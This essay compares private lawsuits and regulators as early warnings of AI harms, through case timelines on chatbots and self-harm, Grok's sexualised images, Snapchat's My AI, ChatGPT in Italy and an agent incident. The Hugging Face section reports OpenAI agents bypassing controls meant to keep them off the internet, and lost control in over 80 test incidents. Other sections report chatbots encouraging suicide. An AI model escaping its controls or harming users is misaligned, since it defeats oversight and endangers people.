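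Suppose a €10 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a €5 billion harm. The expected harm is €50 million, so the safeguard is worth buying, and a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will buy it. If only one such harm in ten leads to a successful lawsuit, the company's expected liability falls to €5 million and it won't buy the safeguard. The same happens if a successful lawsuit is certain but the company has only €500 million to pay with. Biased scoring systems often cause harm that never leads to a successful lawsuit, while catastrophic harm may exceed what a company can pay. Shavell concluded that many activities call for both liability and regulation.

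The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that lawsuits can bring out facts that regulators lack. Regulators often depend on manufacturers for information about a product's dangers, and manufacturers have little reason to volunteer it. Injured people's lawyers can demand internal documents, and they earn more if they find damaging ones.

But most of these facts emerge through disclosure, long after the case begins. At filing, a complaint contains only what the claimants could find out for themselves. Wagner's argument is therefore a better reason to expect good evidence from lawsuits than to expect early warnings.

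### Chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October 2024 in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, and two more families sued on 9 December. On 12 December, 51 days after Garcia sued, the attorney general of Texas opened investigations into Character.AI and fourteen other companies over children's privacy and safety.

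Federal authorities took longer to act. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after his suicide. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. The day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

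On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots that children may use. This was 324 days after Garcia sued and 16 days after the Raines did. The Raines' suit may not have prompted the inquiry, because the FTC had other reasons to act. In mid-August, Reuters had revealed internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.

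Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI over these harms on 1 June 2026, 279 days after the Raines filed theirs. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive trade practices and on public nuisance, and it also names Sam Altman as a defendant. The state tries to show that ChatGPT is unreliable using material that a private lawyer could also have collected. It contrasts OpenAI's advertisements with published research, including a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events.

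Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated their suits, share outside lawyers and use long identical passages in their complaints. The eight complaints are therefore closer to one warning than to eight independent ones. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety while ChatGPT encouraged violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and fed delusions.

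The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

On the day the states sued, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already helped file a dozen suits against OpenAI, filed four more with other lawyers. A California court coordinates many of these cases. Garcia's case ended in the confidential settlements of January 2026, so no jury decided what Character.AI had caused.

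The lead time of 51 days depends on a narrow definition of the harm. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company behind Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that Replika had no effective age check and could endanger children and emotionally fragile people. If the harm is defined more broadly, as companion chatbots endangering minors, the Garante acted 628 days before Garcia was filed. American regulators could have heard of the Italian order, although few American parents would have.

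### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, recorded most of the official steps. Together with the first lawsuits, they give this timeline:

- **2 January 2026:** Paris prosecutors confirmed that they would investigate, after complaints from French lawmakers.
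- **3 January:** India's technology ministry sent X a notice demanding a report on what it was doing to stop the images.
- **5 January:** The British regulator Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself.
- **8 January:** The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.
- **10 and 11 January:** Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
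- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- **14 January:** X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.
- **15 January:** Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York.
- **23 January:** A woman using the name Jane Doe filed a proposed class action in California.
- **26 January:** The Commission opened formal proceedings.

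St. Clair's suit, apparently the earliest, came 13 days after the Paris prosecutors' announcement, and the class action, Doe, came 21 days after it. But both suits preceded the Commission's opening of formal proceedings, St. Clair's by 11 days and Doe by three. Whether the lawsuits came before official action therefore depends on which official step is counted. X had also announced its main restriction by the time St. Clair sued, so the early pressure came from elsewhere.

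*Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Doe posted a photograph of herself on 2 January and found Grok's altered version the next day. X refused to remove it, and more than a hundred people saw it. Her lawyers filed a 30-page complaint within three weeks, which is fast for a class action, but a regulator can send a letter in a day.

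The lawyers also cited analyses by *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, to show the scale of the problem. Another group, AI Forensics, had studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. It found people in "minimal attire" in more than half of the images, Computer Weekly reports.

Later suits raised issues that the regulators had not. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee brought a class action over abuse images of real children. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), alleges that people also made such images through third-party apps that licensed xAI's technology.

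Two more claimants joined the class action in July, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). One is a woman from Wyoming whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one childhood photograph. She alleges that the company sent only one report about her to the American clearing house for child abuse material, and that the report left out the images and the stepfather's IP address. Ofcom (2026) had listed the subjects of its investigation as risk assessments, removal of illegal content, privacy and age checks, but not the quality of such reports.

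Neither route has produced a final decision. In late September 2026, eight months after Doe sued, the judge in the women's class action was still ruling on where and when the case should proceed. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas. The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

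Legislators were faster than either. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the EU ban, 321 days after St. Clair sued. As Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers must build in safeguards against such images, so the rule covers companies that no claimant has sued. However, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began.

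### Snapchat's My AI

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap on 6 October 2023, about six months after Snap made its chatbot, My AI, available to all British users. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks, especially for users aged 13 to 17. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

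The German federation vzbv sued Snap in June 2024, so its warning came about eight months after the ICO's. The ICO examined whether Snap had assessed the risks on paper, while vzbv challenged what Snap did with the data. In September 2026 the Cologne court ruled against Snap's use of chats for advertising. Parents could not have learned from the ICO's closure of its case whether that advertising was lawful.

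### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI itself gave the public warning when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company announced the incident on 21 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August. OpenAI followed with a report on 26 August, acknowledging that the models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

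California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. Two weeks later the eight states cited the break-in, and Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The four nonprofits that want to freeze AI development sued on 12 November, and were apparently the first private claimants to rely on the incident. They sued at least 43 days after California announced its investigation, but four days before California filed its own lawsuit.

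The state's suit of 16 November includes information the nonprofits could not have had. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may dispute the state's count. Still, Wagner praises private lawyers for this kind of discovery, and here a public authority made it within seven weeks of its subpoena. The newspapers suing OpenAI needed almost two years to get an order for 20 million chat logs.

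OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection may be fair, but it suggests that the danger extends beyond OpenAI. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If so, no regulator or claimant, including Bonta's own office, acted in time.

### Italy and ChatGPT

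The Garante is the clearest example of a regulator acting first. On 30 March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for training on such data, did not inform the people concerned and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to training and an age check.

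On 28 June, 90 days after the Italian regulator's order, a group of Americans brought a large class action over the use of personal data to train ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had changed the service in Italy.

The table compares the five cases. For Grok it uses St. Clair's individual suit.

| Harm | Earliest known private suit | First formal public step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm, US | *Garcia*, 22 October 2024 | Texas investigation, 12 December 2024 | +51 days |
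| Sexualised images made with Grok | St. Clair, 15 January 2026 | Paris prosecutors, 2 January 2026 | −13 days |
| My AI and users' data | vzbv, June 2024 | ICO notice, 6 October 2023 | About −8 months |
| Hugging Face break-in | Nonprofits, 12 November 2026 | California's investigation, by 30 September 2026 | At least −43 days |
| ChatGPT and personal data | US class action, 28 June 2023 | Garante order, 30 March 2023 | −90 days |

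A lawsuit can have a positive lead time over the authorities and still come after the harm. Garcia sued before the authorities acted, but 237 days after Sewell's death.

### Power to inspect, freedom to sue

A regulator's great advantage is that it can examine a company before anyone is hurt. The FTC can order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of anything. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to update their risk assessments before making significant changes, and Ofcom can fine platforms that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block a site.

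EU law similarly requires the largest platforms to assess a risky new function before launching it. The European Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X did this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Claimants normally get no internal documents until they sue.

Regulators had these powers but did not prevent the Grok scandal. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, although Grok was part of the platform. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025. An inspector could have discovered this quickly, but outside testing would not have revealed it. The FTC had also included xAI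 in its inquiry into companion chatbots three months before the images appeared.

Regulators may also hold back for political reasons. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on Europe to enforce its platform rules less strictly. Within the United States, Hendrix and Jahangir had found no official response to the Grok images from any federal regulatory agency by mid-January. The federal government was also a Grok customer, and agencies continued to use it. Lawfare reports that experts and civil society groups had already warned the White House that Grok's protections fell below industry norms.

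St. Clair and Doe needed nobody's approval to sue. This independence is probably the strongest argument for private suits as a warning system, because it matters most when the authorities are unwilling to act. But it does not protect claimants from the company. xAI responded to St. Clair by suing her in Texas, arguing that she had broken X's terms by filing in New York.

State attorneys general can demand documents, as regulators can, and they can act when the federal government does not, as private claimants can. The attorneys general of Florida and the eight other states did not wait for federal action on chatbots. But most attorneys general are elected, so their choice of cases may depend partly on what voters care about.

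### What the public gets to read

Anyone can usually read an American complaint on the day the claimants file it. The Raines' complaint included long extracts from their son's conversations, which showed other parents what such exchanges look like. The FTC published its questions to the chatbot companies but keeps their individual answers confidential. It may eventually publish a general report, but that can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

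The FTC can be even less informative about individual companies. In January 2025 it announced that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI's risks to young users, but it did not publish the complaint. Regulators may also share little with one another. In Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X Just Not Together*, an Ofcom spokesperson acknowledged that national rules limit information sharing within an international network of online safety regulators.

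A public authority that goes to court tells the public more, as California did with its figure of 80 incidents. A settlement can cut off information from a private suit at any time, as happened with Character.AI.

### When the alarm is false

A complaint contains allegations that lawyers write to persuade, and a judge who lets a case proceed has usually not checked them. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action from August 2026 alleging that xAI feeds abusive images generated by Grok back into its training. This would be an important discovery if true, but nobody outside the company can yet say whether it is.

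Lawyers for the Tennessee teenagers say that Stability AI removed safeguards from its image generator because users disliked them. The company calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong". A jury may have to decide, or the parties may settle before the question is resolved.

The rate of false alarms is unknown because most of these suits are pending or have settled. It could be high even if lawyers choose their cases well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI products are dangerous, and lawyers sue over 60% of the dangerous ones but only 5% of the safe ones. They would bring 60 justified suits and 45 unjustified ones, so 43% of the suits would be false alarms. This percentage depends heavily on how common dangerous products are, which nobody knows.

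Regulators make mistakes too, and these can be just as hard to identify. Snap redid its risk assessment because of the ICO's notice, so the notice was not clearly a false alarm, even though it ended without a penalty. A regulator's mistakes may also do more damage. If the Garante was wrong about ChatGPT, it deprived Italy of the service for four weeks, whereas an unfounded complaint mostly leaves the defendant with legal fees and some bad press.

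### Harms that neither caught

Until California sent its subpoena, neither regulators nor claimants had noticed the incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not disclose. Nobody outside the company could have sued over them, because the agents misbehaved during internal tests. Companies that have received no subpoena may have had similar incidents.

Misuse of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, is even harder to detect. Stability AI generally cannot see what users ask its models to do, so there may be no logs for a regulator or claimant to obtain. The police may find the images only when they search an offender's phone or computer.

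Even with chatbots, the suits cover only a small part of what happens. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Most were probably in distress for reasons other than ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. But if it made matters worse for one in a thousand, that would be 1,200 people in one week, compared with the 16 suits that Tech Justice Law has helped file against OpenAI.

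Harms that the people affected do not recognize are the least likely to surface. An applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may blame the job market. Florida alleges that ChatGPT weakens users' critical thinking, but hardly anyone would notice this in themselves, and it would be very hard to prove in an individual case.

### Why famous cases flatter lawsuits

*Garcia* and *Raine* are widely known because the families sued. Suppose private claimants are first to raise 20 of every 100 AI harms and regulators the other 80. If newspapers widely cover half of the claimants' cases but only one in twenty of the regulators', the public will hear about ten cases from claimants and four from regulators. Lawsuits will then seem to provide 71% of the early warnings, when they actually provide 20%.

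This bias makes the timelines less favourable to lawsuits than they appear. The Italian action on ChatGPT should not count, because it was included as an example of a fast regulator. The other four cases became widely known partly through lawsuits, yet claimants were ahead of regulators in only one of them.

Four cases are too few to establish a rate. In Xiao and colleagues' much larger collection of AI incidents, regulators and government bodies led most investigations. This is consistent with the same pattern, but the authority that leads an investigation may not have been the first to act.
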